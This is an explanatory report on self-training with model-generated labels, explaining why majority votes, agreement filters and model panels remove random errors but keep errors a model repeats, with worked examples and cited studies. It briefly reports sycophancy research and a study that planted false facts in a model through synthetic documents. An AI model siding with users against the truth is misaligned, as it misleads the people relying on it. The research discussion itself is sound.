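# Systematic errors in self-generated labels: why agreement checks and filters cannot remove them

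## What are bootstrapped labels, and in what ways can they be wrong?

In ordinary supervised training, each example a machine-learning model learns from has a label, such as the right answer to a problem or a judgement of whether a response was good. A gold label comes from an authoritative source outside the model, such as an answer key or an expert's measurement. A bootstrapped label comes from the model itself or an earlier version of it. Bootstrapped labels are often called "pseudo-labels" in the literature, and learning from them is called "self-training". Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count this among the earliest approaches to learning from mostly unlabelled data.

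Training a model on its own answers may teach it to repeat its mistakes. The usual remedy is to discard doubtful answers before training, using a vote among several attempts or a similar check. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

### The loop and its filters

Multiplication makes a good first case because anyone can check the answers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) and trained them with gold labels on products of numbers up to five digits long, with the working written out. Then they ran a loop:

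1. The models answer problems slightly harder than any in their training data, for instance a six-digit number times a one-digit number.
2. A filter discards some of the answers.
3. The models train again, on the gold labels plus the answers that survived.
4. The problems get a digit longer and the cycle repeats.

Lee and colleagues used two filters. Most wrong answers were too short, often because a step of the working was missing, so they dropped any output more than ten characters shorter than the longest in its batch. They also trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of the five produced it. On problems of five digits by six, the models averaged 31% correct, but 93.3% of the labels that passed the vote were correct. With no filter, accuracy on six-by-six problems was 13.7% after seven rounds. Using both filters brought it close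 to perfect, and by round 31 the models could multiply two nine-digit numbers without gold labels for anything longer than five digits.

Of the surviving labels, 93.3% were correct, so about one in fifteen was wrong. Each wrong label passed the vote because at least four of the five models had produced the same wrong string of digits. A majority vote won by a wrong answer is called a false majority. The false majorities did little harm in this experiment, but chance does not explain them, because long strings of digits hardly ever match by luck.

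Retraining has no way to tell such a label from a good one. In the general form that Amini and colleagues give, training looks for the model $h$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|\tilde X|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in \tilde X}\ell(h(x),\tilde y)$$

plus a term that discourages overly complex models. $S$ is the set of $m$ gold-labelled examples, $\tilde X$ the set of bootstrapped ones, $\ell$ a penalty for disagreeing with the label, and $\gamma$ a weight. The bootstrapped label $\tilde y$ enters exactly as the gold label $y$ does. If $\tilde y$ is wrong, the second sum pulls the model toward the wrong answer, and the only protection lies in $\gamma$ and in the choice of which examples to admit.

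That choice also does much of the useful work. A classifier that labels everything at once and retrains on the lot, Amini and colleagues note, ends up performing just as it did before. (On an easier task, addition with the digits written in reverse, Lee and colleagues got from 16 digits to 100 with no filter at all, but there the slow lengthening of the problems arguably does the selecting.)

People accept labels of this quality mostly because the alternative is no labels. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues describe why human supervision runs short. Every new task needs its own answer or test, which is expensive in expert domains. Open-ended tasks may have several good answers and no answer key. When tasks approach or exceed what experts can do, human graders may need a model's help to find the errors. A model can label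 its own data using some computing time.

A few filters are common. A majority vote takes the most frequent answer among several samples as the label, and an agreement filter also drops the question if too few samples agree. A confidence threshold keeps a label only if the model gave it a high enough probability. In self-grading, the model scores its own candidate answers and training favours the highest-scoring ones. A check for agreement across prompts keeps an answer only if the model gives it again when the question is reworded.

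None of these methods uses information from outside the model. Amini and colleagues observe that a stricter threshold relies more on the model's confidence, which a small set of gold labels may have biased. Yang and colleagues note that consensus voting can similarly reinforce a wrong answer that was dominant at the start.

### How errors recur

Random labelling errors occur independently of the question and of each other. A systematic error comes from a stable property of the labeller, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do. It may recur when the model answers the same question again, when it answers a different question, or when a different model answers. People easily confuse these three cases, which need different checks.

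Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer on ten different days. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the language-model version of this a self-consistent error. Its working definition is that the model's answer with randomness switched off is wrong, and that 15 further answers, drawn with some randomness, all mean the same thing. Which errors qualify depends on the level of randomness. Tan and colleagues used a fairly low one (a temperature of 0.5), and the answers to some of the same questions would presumably vary at a higher temperature.

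Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, treat the same property as a matter of degree. They put each question to a fixed model at least 30 times, on some benchmarks changing the worked examples in the prompt as well, and split its error in the manner of classical statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the pull toward one particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter among answers. A second attempt often fixes an error that is mostly variance. An error that is all bias is a self-consistent error. (Hägele and colleagues call the variance share "error-incoherence", an unlucky clash of terms, because "coherent" in what follows describes errors on different questions.)

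A payroll clerk who believes that overtime pays double, when the contract says time and a half, will calculate too much pay for every timesheet that includes overtime. Such errors are coherent, meaning that they all go in the same direction because one rule produces them.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how training treats such a rule. He trained models from scratch on a corpus in which each mathematics problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability each model put on the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. The largest model in the main series scored 59% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when a single false rule produced all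 the wrong solutions of a given type. The smaller models scored lower still with the false rule, though a difference in solution length explains most of the shortfall below 50%. Training therefore made the consistently false solutions about as probable as the correct ones. Two results weaken the contrast with random errors. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution even when the errors were random, and one false rule of a different construction did receive less probability than the truth, for reasons Krestnikov could not determine.

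An error can be self-consistent without being coherent. Someone who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia may know every other capital. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a language model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested whether related behaviour changed too. When they edited the model's weights directly, they often changed one aspect of a fact while related behaviour stayed the same. When they trained the model on some 40,000 synthetic documents that presented the fact as true, it also affected tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The experiment measured this spread but not whether the model repeated its answers to the same question, so it illustrates the difference between self-consistency and coherence more than it proves it. The reverse is also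 possible. A clerk who applies the double rate only when tired makes coherent errors, but a second pass over the same timesheet would often catch them.

A wrong rule harms training much more than an isolated wrong capital, which spoils only one label. The rule spoils every label it is used to produce, and the retrained model may also apply it to questions that were never in the training set.

Whether another model can help depends partly on cross-model correlation, the tendency of different models to be wrong on the same questions and in the same way. Two pupils who learned a date from the same misprinted textbook will confirm each other's wrong answer. The evidence on models looks contradictory at first. In one encouraging result, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error.

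Different models often make the same errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Shared ancestry explains some of this, but apparently not all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions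 both got wrong. It also finds that more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The denominator of the 9.6% includes all the questions that the second model got right. The 87% covers only models that had already failed, and with three wrong options to choose from, some agreement is expected by chance. A second model will often be right where the first is consistently wrong, but where it is also wrong, it will probably give the same wrong answer. How much a second model helps therefore depends on the pair of models and on the subject.

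Patterned errors can do more or less damage than random ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) studies ways to get a model to report what it knows without gold labels. The resulting labels worked substantially better as examples for Llama models than gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, perhaps because they fitted the model's own understanding of the task. Lee and colleagues found the opposite in arithmetic when they deliberately injected errors into the training data. Dropped digits and digits off by one, the mistakes their models actually made, did more harm than random numbers of the same length. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how a set of labels will affect the model that trains on it.

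### Misconceptions and values

The errors so far could all be misconceptions, where the model has some fact or rule wrong and an encyclopedia or a contract would settle it. Other systematic errors come from what training has led the model to favour. A familiar example is sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more readily when it arrived as a follow-up in conversation than when they had to judge both answers side by side. This is a good reason not to treat sycophancy as a false belief, because it is hard to see why the presentation should matter if the model simply had the fact wrong.

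Self-grading can fail because the model has a fact wrong or because its grading standard is flawed. If a model gives a wrong date and then grades its own answer, it may well repeat the mistake, but the standard is still correctness, so a reference book could show that the grade is wrong. If a model praises a bad business plan and then grades the response for helpfulness, its standard may count supporting the user as part of being helpful. In that case the praise meets the standard, and the grader has no error to detect.

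Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested a similar mechanism. They turned values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading rubrics for an automated judge, and trained a small Llama model using the judge's scores. Training with rubrics that stressed the value produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with paired rubrics that played it down. This is a modest effect in a single model, for values chosen because they seemed likely to produce it. Values drawn at random moved the rate in both directions. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but the size of its effect in practice is still unknown.

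Gold labels are also harder to get here. Agreeing with a user who is right is not an error, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to establish whether each user's claim was valid before they could count agreement as an error. Claims about morals or personal experience have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether they are valid.

Each filter varies something and holds the rest fixed. Voting varies the random draw, rewording varies the prompt, and using a second model varies the weights and perhaps the training data. Self-grading changes the task from answering to judging but keeps the same model. The rest of this report examines which of these errors each kind of check can remove and which pass into the next round of training.

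## Why do voting and filtering remove random errors but not shared ones?

A majority vote estimates which answer a model gives most often. Extra samples make that estimate more precise, but they add no information about whether the answer is true. The mathematics behind this also shows when a filter improves a set of bootstrapped labels and when it makes them worse.

### What a vote converges on

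Suppose that each sample for a question gives answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$, independently of the other samples. By the law of large numbers, the share of votes for each answer approaches $p(a)$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. If one answer is more probable than any other, the vote therefore returns it almost every time once $n is large enough, whether or not it is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) extend this result to a set of questions in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The vote's accuracy approaches the fraction of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right, and taking more samples does not change that limit.

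Convergence is quick whichever answer leads. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound for each case. If there are $m$ possible answers and the probability of the correct one exceeds that of its closest rival by $\Delta$, then

$$P(\text{vote wrong})\le (m-1)\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

If some wrong answer leads the correct one by $\gamma$, then

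$$P(\text{vote right})\le e^{-n\gamma^2/2}.$$

So the extra samples that remove an occasional slip on one question entrench a mistake on another, at the same kind of exponential rate. (The bounds are loose. For a yes/no question that the model gets right 70% of the time, 25 samples give a bound of 13.5% on the vote's error. The exact figure is 1.7%.)

The correct answer can win with less than half the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer a model gives only 20% of the time still wins if its other answers all differ from one another. Bay and Yearick analysed logs of a small Llama model that had answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH-500 benchmark) 256 times. The correct answer was the most frequent one on 45% of the problems but made up more than half the answers on only 20%, so it won without a majority on about 25%.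 Voting raised accuracy from about 27% for a single sample to 45%. The correct answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, so it appeared but lost the vote on roughly 43%.

Voting on open-ended questions therefore relies on wrong answers differing from one another. It worked well on Lee and colleagues' multiplication problems partly because a slip can produce many different numbers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers matched in Qwen3 models, whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same MATH-500 problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% of the time with it on. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

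That alone would make voting less effective, but reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct shrank by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a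 question that a model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one that it gets right 60% of the time can gain up to 40.

### How much is a correlated vote worth?

The argument so far assumed independent votes. Different models voting on the same question tend to fail together, and a standard formula gives the cost. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if vote $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that any two have correlation $r$. Each $Y_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs adds a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$. The share of right votes therefore has variance

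$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p)+n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)\Big]=p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

Independent votes would have variance $p(1-p)/n$. The $n$ correlated votes are thus only as informative about $p$ as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the same steps for language models, and Bay and Yearick trace the formula to survey statistics, where people from one household tend to answer alike. With $n=25$ and $r=0.2$, the effective number is $25/5.8$, or about 4.3. A hundred such votes are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than $1/r=5$.

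Real panels of models do about this badly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

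Other panels give similar numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, giving about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still beat each of its members, whereas in Kohli's study the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be useful, but the lower correlation across families suggests adding a judge from a new model family before adding a new prompt.

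We have to apply the formula more carefully when all the votes come from one model. For a given question and fixed settings, repeated samples are independent draws. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of the same model and found a leftover correlation of only 0.0007. Pooling many questions produces a large correlation, because one wrong answer suggests that the question is hard for the model and that it will probably get it wrong again.

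Pooling right and wrong answers can also make a good judge seem to have correlated errors. A judge that accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would have perfectly correlated votes on the pooled data, although it made no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by computing the correlation separately for right and wrong answers.

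### A thousand questions

Suppose a model labels 1,000 yes/no questions. On 900 of them, each sampled answer is right with probability 0.7. The other 100 involve a misconception, and each sampled answer is right with probability 0.1. Across all 1,000 questions, a single sample is right $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.1=64\%$ of the time.

Now take a majority vote of 25. On an ordinary question the vote is right if at least 13 samples are, which has probability

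$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{25-k}\approx 0.983.$$

That gives about 884 correct labels out of 900. On a misconception question, the same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.7 gives the vote less than a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, so all 100 labels are wrong. Voting has raised accuracy from 64% to 88%. Of the 116 wrong labels that remain, 16 are random errors and 100 come from the misconception. More samples would remove only the 16 random errors, so accuracy would not rise above 90%.

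The next step is an agreement filter that keeps a label only if at least 20 of the 25 samples agree. An ordinary question passes with the right answer 19.3% of the time, which leaves about 174 correct labels, and it practically never passes with the wrong one. A misconception question passes with the wrong answer 96.7% of the time, which leaves about 97 wrong labels. The filter removes all 16 chance errors but only 3 of the 100 systematic ones, along with 710 correct labels. Of the 271 labels left, 36% are wrong, compared with 12% before filtering.

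The damage comes from how few correct labels survive. If a filter keeps a fraction $k_w$ of the wrong labels and $k_c$ of the correct ones, then

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}}\ \text{after}\;=\;\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}}\ \text{before}\;\times\;\frac{k_w}{k_c}.$$

Here $k_w$ is 84% and $k_c$ is 20%, so the ratio of wrong to correct labels roughly quadruples. Changing either probability in the example changes the result:

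| Chance that a sample is right (ordinary / misconception) | Accuracy of the vote | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Wrong share before filter | Wrong share after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.1 | 88.4% | 174 | 97 | 11.6% | 35.7% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 90.0% | 870 | 97 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 90.0% | 174 | 3 | 10.0% | 1.7% |

With 0.9 instead of 0.7, the model repeats its right and wrong answers equally reliably, so the filter neither helps nor harms. When the misconception is weak and samples are right 40% of the time, the wrong answer still wins most votes, but seldom by as much as 20 to 5, so the filter works very well.

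The effective number of votes is a poor measure of label quality. Pooled over all the questions, the samples in the 0.7 / 0.1 case have a correlation of 0.14, so 25 of them count as 5.7 independent votes. In the 0.9 / 0.1 case, the correlation is 0.39 and 25 samples count as only 2.4 independent votes, although the labels are more accurate.

The filters that have been measured mostly help, though sometimes only slightly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the same 80% threshold with data from 53 members of a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, 77% of gpt-4.1's votes passed the threshold. Of those, 48% were wrong, compared with 52% of all its votes. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, the threshold cut the share of wrong votes from 42% to 28%.

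In Bahuguna's experiment, Qwen's votes were right 52.5% of the time in the group with the highest agreement, well above its average. Llama's were right only 28.6% of the time, slightly below its average of 31.3%, so a filter would have made its labels worse. (Few of its votes reached that level of agreement, so the difference may be noise.)

Li and Long found more weak errors than strong ones on MATH-500. With nine samples per problem from gpt-4.1-mini, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems, but got six or more votes on only 6.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 27.2% and 11.8%. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise treats agreement as a graded signal. It reports scores of 0.61 to 0.85 for how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

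All these models are small or more than a year old. Current models would answer many more of the questions correctly, which would bring the ordinary questions closer to the 0.9 case. But higher accuracy doesn't show how consistently a model repeats its remaining errors.

### When training finds the right rule anyway

Wrong labels need not produce a wrong model. Training fits one rule to many examples, and the rule can be right where individual labels are not. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved the classic result for random label noise. Suppose that a true rule assigns yes or no to every input, and that noise then flips each label independently with probability $\eta$. Consider a candidate rule that differs from the true one on a fraction $d$ of the inputs. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is unflipped, or if the rule is right and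 the label is flipped. The total rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta)+(1-d)\eta=\eta+d(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule has $d=0$ and disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. If $\eta$ is below one half, $1-2\eta$ is positive and every other rule disagrees with more of them. For example, when 30% of the labels are flipped, the true rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of the inputs disagrees with 34%. Given enough examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore close to the true one.

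The noise makes learning more expensive. To choose among $N$ rules and end up, with probability $1-\delta$, with one that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples. (If nobody knows $\eta$, an upper bound below one half takes its place.) Compared with clean labels, this formula asks for about 6 times as many examples at a flip rate of 0.3 and 100 times as many at 0.45. At one half the labels are coin tosses. Above one half they fit the opposite of the true rule better than the rule itself.

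A misconception does not flip labels evenly. Let the flip rate $\eta(x)$ depend on the input $x$. The same calculation gives any rule $h$ a disagreement rate of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(1-2\eta(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\text{ is wrong}\}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Where $\eta(x)$ is below one half, being wrong adds to the disagreement. Where it exceeds one half, the factor $1-2\eta(x)$ is negative, and a rule fits the labels better by being wrong.

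*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a method which learns to classify the noisy labels as well as possible also does so for the clean ones, even when the flip rate varies with the input, provided the rate stays below one half for every input. A low average flip rate does not guarantee this.

In the thousand-question example, 36% of the single-sample labels are wrong, which is well below half, and the true rule disagrees with that 36%. A rule that is wrong on every misconception question and right on all others disagrees with only 28% of the labels, so training that minimises disagreement selects this false rule. Each round of cleaning makes the false rule fit the labels better. It disagrees with 1.6% of them after the vote and practically none after the filter, while the true rule disagrees with 11.6% and 35.7%.

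This assumes that the learner can pick out the 100 questions. If they share a topic, one false rule covers them all, and the wrong labels' effects on the model's weights add up. If they have nothing recognisable in common, correct labels on similar questions may lead the learner back to the right answers. This idea underlies results on when retraining a model on its own labels corrects them.

The harm that errors do depends heavily on where they fall, as a worst-case result shows. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li let an adversary replace a share of the training examples with anything. As Angluin and Laird summarise the result, for a very wide range of problems no method can get its error rate below $\varepsilon$ if the adversary controls a share of $\varepsilon$ or more. Well-chosen errors in 5% of the examples can therefore rule out accuracy above 95%, even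 though random flips of 30% are tolerable. No adversary chooses a model's misconceptions, so they will usually do less harm than this, but the overall error rate isn't enough to tell how much less.

### Two worlds with the same outputs

Kearns and Li derive their limits by letting an adversary arrange the errors so that two different true rules produce identical-looking data. Every check that uses only a model's own outputs is limited for the same reason.

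In the overtime example, suppose the contract pays time and a half in one world and double in the other, and a model that learned from sources that give the rate as double behaves identically in both. Let $O$ be its samples, stated confidence, answers to reworded questions and criticisms of its own work, which together have the same distribution in both worlds. Let $f$ be any procedure that turns $O$ into a label, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Then $f(O)$ also has the same distribution in both worlds. If $f$ returns "double" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ in the world where the contract pays double and at most $1-q$ in the other, so no procedure can be right more than half the time in both.

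Allowing $f$ to discard doubtful labels does not help, because it will keep "double" equally often whether that answer is true or false. More samples only give a better estimate of a distribution that is the same in both worlds. Retraining on the outputs does not help either, because it starts from the same model and labels in both worlds and so produces the same result. Li and Long make this point in practical terms: without gold labels, one can certify that a vote has found the model's most frequent answer, but not that the answer is correct.

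The argument applies where the model would have learned the same thing whichever answer was true. It does not show that such pairs of worlds are common. If Canberra were not the capital of Australia, much of what people write about the country would be different, and so would the outputs of a model trained on it. A model's answers often carry information about the truth, which is why voting works as well as it does.

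Shared errors can still be detected in several ways, most directly by checking labels against other data. In the worked example, checking a random 50 of the 271 surviving labels against a gold source would turn up about 18 errors, enough to reveal that the filter had failed. Running a calculation also provides outside evidence. In Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a checking model translates each solution into a Python program and runs it, and solutions whose answers match the program's output get extra votes. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a small model trained this way reached 20.8%, compared with 15.8% when it trained on a plain majority vote. This method should catch arithmetic errors, but it is less likely to catch a misreading of the problem if the checking model misreads it in the same way.

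Comparing a model's answers to related questions can also expose an error, because the two worlds are indistinguishable only if they match on every output, not just on the answer to one question. For example, a model might state that overtime pays double but apply time and a half when filling in a payslip. The contradiction shows that one of the answers is wrong, though not which.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, examine the working instead. They found that correct solutions tend to settle on their final answer early, while incorrect ones shift between answers for longer, and they used this difference as a training reward. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 68.2% on competition mathematics, compared with 65.4% for the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt. But their analysis does not cover self-consistent errors. It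 focuses on questions that draw several different answers, because identical answers leave nothing to compare.

The remaining option is to assume something about the errors, which means treating one of the two worlds as impossible or unlikely. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for finding wrong labels in a dataset and lists their assumptions. Some methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class, others assume that similar examples should have the same label, and many treat a model's low confidence in a label as a sign that it is wrong. These assumptions are sensible for careless annotators but fit a misconception badly, because its errors cluster in one topic, neighbouring examples may carry the same wrong label, and the model is confident in all of them.

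## How common are errors that a model repeats every time, and can it detect them itself?

The thousand-question example assumed that the model had a misconception on a tenth of the questions. The real share matters a great deal for self-training. It also matters whether anything in the model reveals these errors, because a model that could flag them could drop the wrong labels before training. Tan and colleagues measured both.

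### Counting repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 70 billion) on two sets of short factual questions, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 further samples matched it, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. Two answers matched if a program classified each as implying the other.

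Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, the kind that voting can also remove. The number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly with model size, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

If the count stays level as models get larger, the larger models aren't necessarily repeating the smaller models' mistakes. A larger model may correct some of them but settle on a fixed wrong answer to questions where a smaller one guessed, and the totals don't show whether this happened. Mistakes in the answer key would also keep the count from falling, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong every time. Tan and colleagues found that only one of 300 grades disagreed with human annotation, but that check seems to test the grader, not the key.

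The count also depends on how many samples must give the same wrong answer. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9, all 15 samples match it only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of the time, but it passes the 20-out-of-25 filter from the worked example 96.7% of the time. Requiring all 15 samples to match therefore misses many errors that would end up in a training set.

The low sampling temperature has the opposite effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the model's probabilities for the next word and rescales them. Suppose a one-word wrong answer has a probability of 80% at temperature 1, and its only rival has 20%. At 0.5, these become 94% and 6%. The chance that all 15 samples give the wrong answer then rises from 3.5% to 40%, so the counts mean little without these settings.

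On harder questions, repeated errors can be common. Ding called a GPQA Diamond question confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. For gpt-4.1, 28% of the questions were confidently wrong for every course member who ran them. The same comparison gave 14% for gpt-4.1-mini, although its votes were right only slightly more often (52% against 48%). Here too, the larger model repeated itself more.

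Some of this repetition comes from the order of the answer options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, and gpt-4.1's majority vote chose the same answer content in every order on only 56% of them. An error can therefore recur in every sample of one prompt but disappear when the options are reordered. Ding also suspects that a few of the questions have wrong answer keys.

Nobody appears to have published a count using Tan and colleagues' definition for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Althoubi comes closest. He found that reasoning made Qwen3's errors rarer but more alike. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so harder remaining problems don't fully explain the increase. He also calculated how often every sample was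 wrong, but withdrew the result because it depends too much on a model's overall accuracy.

Ding ran a small test on three Claude models that reason internally. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, was sampled ten times per question and reached 80% agreement among its answers on 88% of 48 GPQA questions. Of those agreed answers, 36% were wrong. This suggests that reasoning had not stopped models from confidently repeating errors, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so, because the test used few samples and had no control over temperature. Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.7.

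### Why detectors miss them

An error detector gives each answer a confidence score. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence scores than correct ones.

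Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector. The first averages the model's log-probabilities for the words of its answer. In the second, P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is true, and the score is the probability it gives to "true". The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies across samples. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained on gold labels to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. Each detector was tested on two sets, one with inconsistent errors and one with self-consistent errors, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers in both.

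| Detector | Inconsistent errors (Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ) | Self-consistent errors (Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ) | Inconsistent errors (all tests) | Self-consistent errors (all tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
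| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The last two columns give the range across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets.

Semantic entropy does worst, for a simple reason. The method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It groups sampled answers by meaning, estimates the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$, and computes

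$$SE=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c).$$

If every sample means the same thing, there is one group with probability 1 and the entropy is zero. That is the lowest possible value, so no correct answer can look more certain than a self-consistent error. Suppose that a share $q$ of the correct answers also have zero entropy. Those tie with the errors, and the others look less certain, so the AUROC is $q/2$, which is at most 0.5. (Two of the measured scores are slightly higher, presumably because the grouping makes mistakes and the detector used only ten samples.)

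The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 therefore follows largely from how Tan and colleagues defined the errors. It confirms that the method can't detect them, but it isn't independent evidence about language models. The other detectors' declines are more informative because they don't follow from the definition in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They excluded misconceptions learned from training data, false answers given in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They stated that the method does not help when outputs are "systematically bad".

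They also argued that confabulations were a main category of error. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 at detecting errors of all kinds. A classifier trained on the models' internal states, which could in principle catch other kinds of error too, averaged 0.69. But these results came from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. If the scaling pattern in Tan and colleagues' results continues, confabulations make up a smaller share of errors in larger models.

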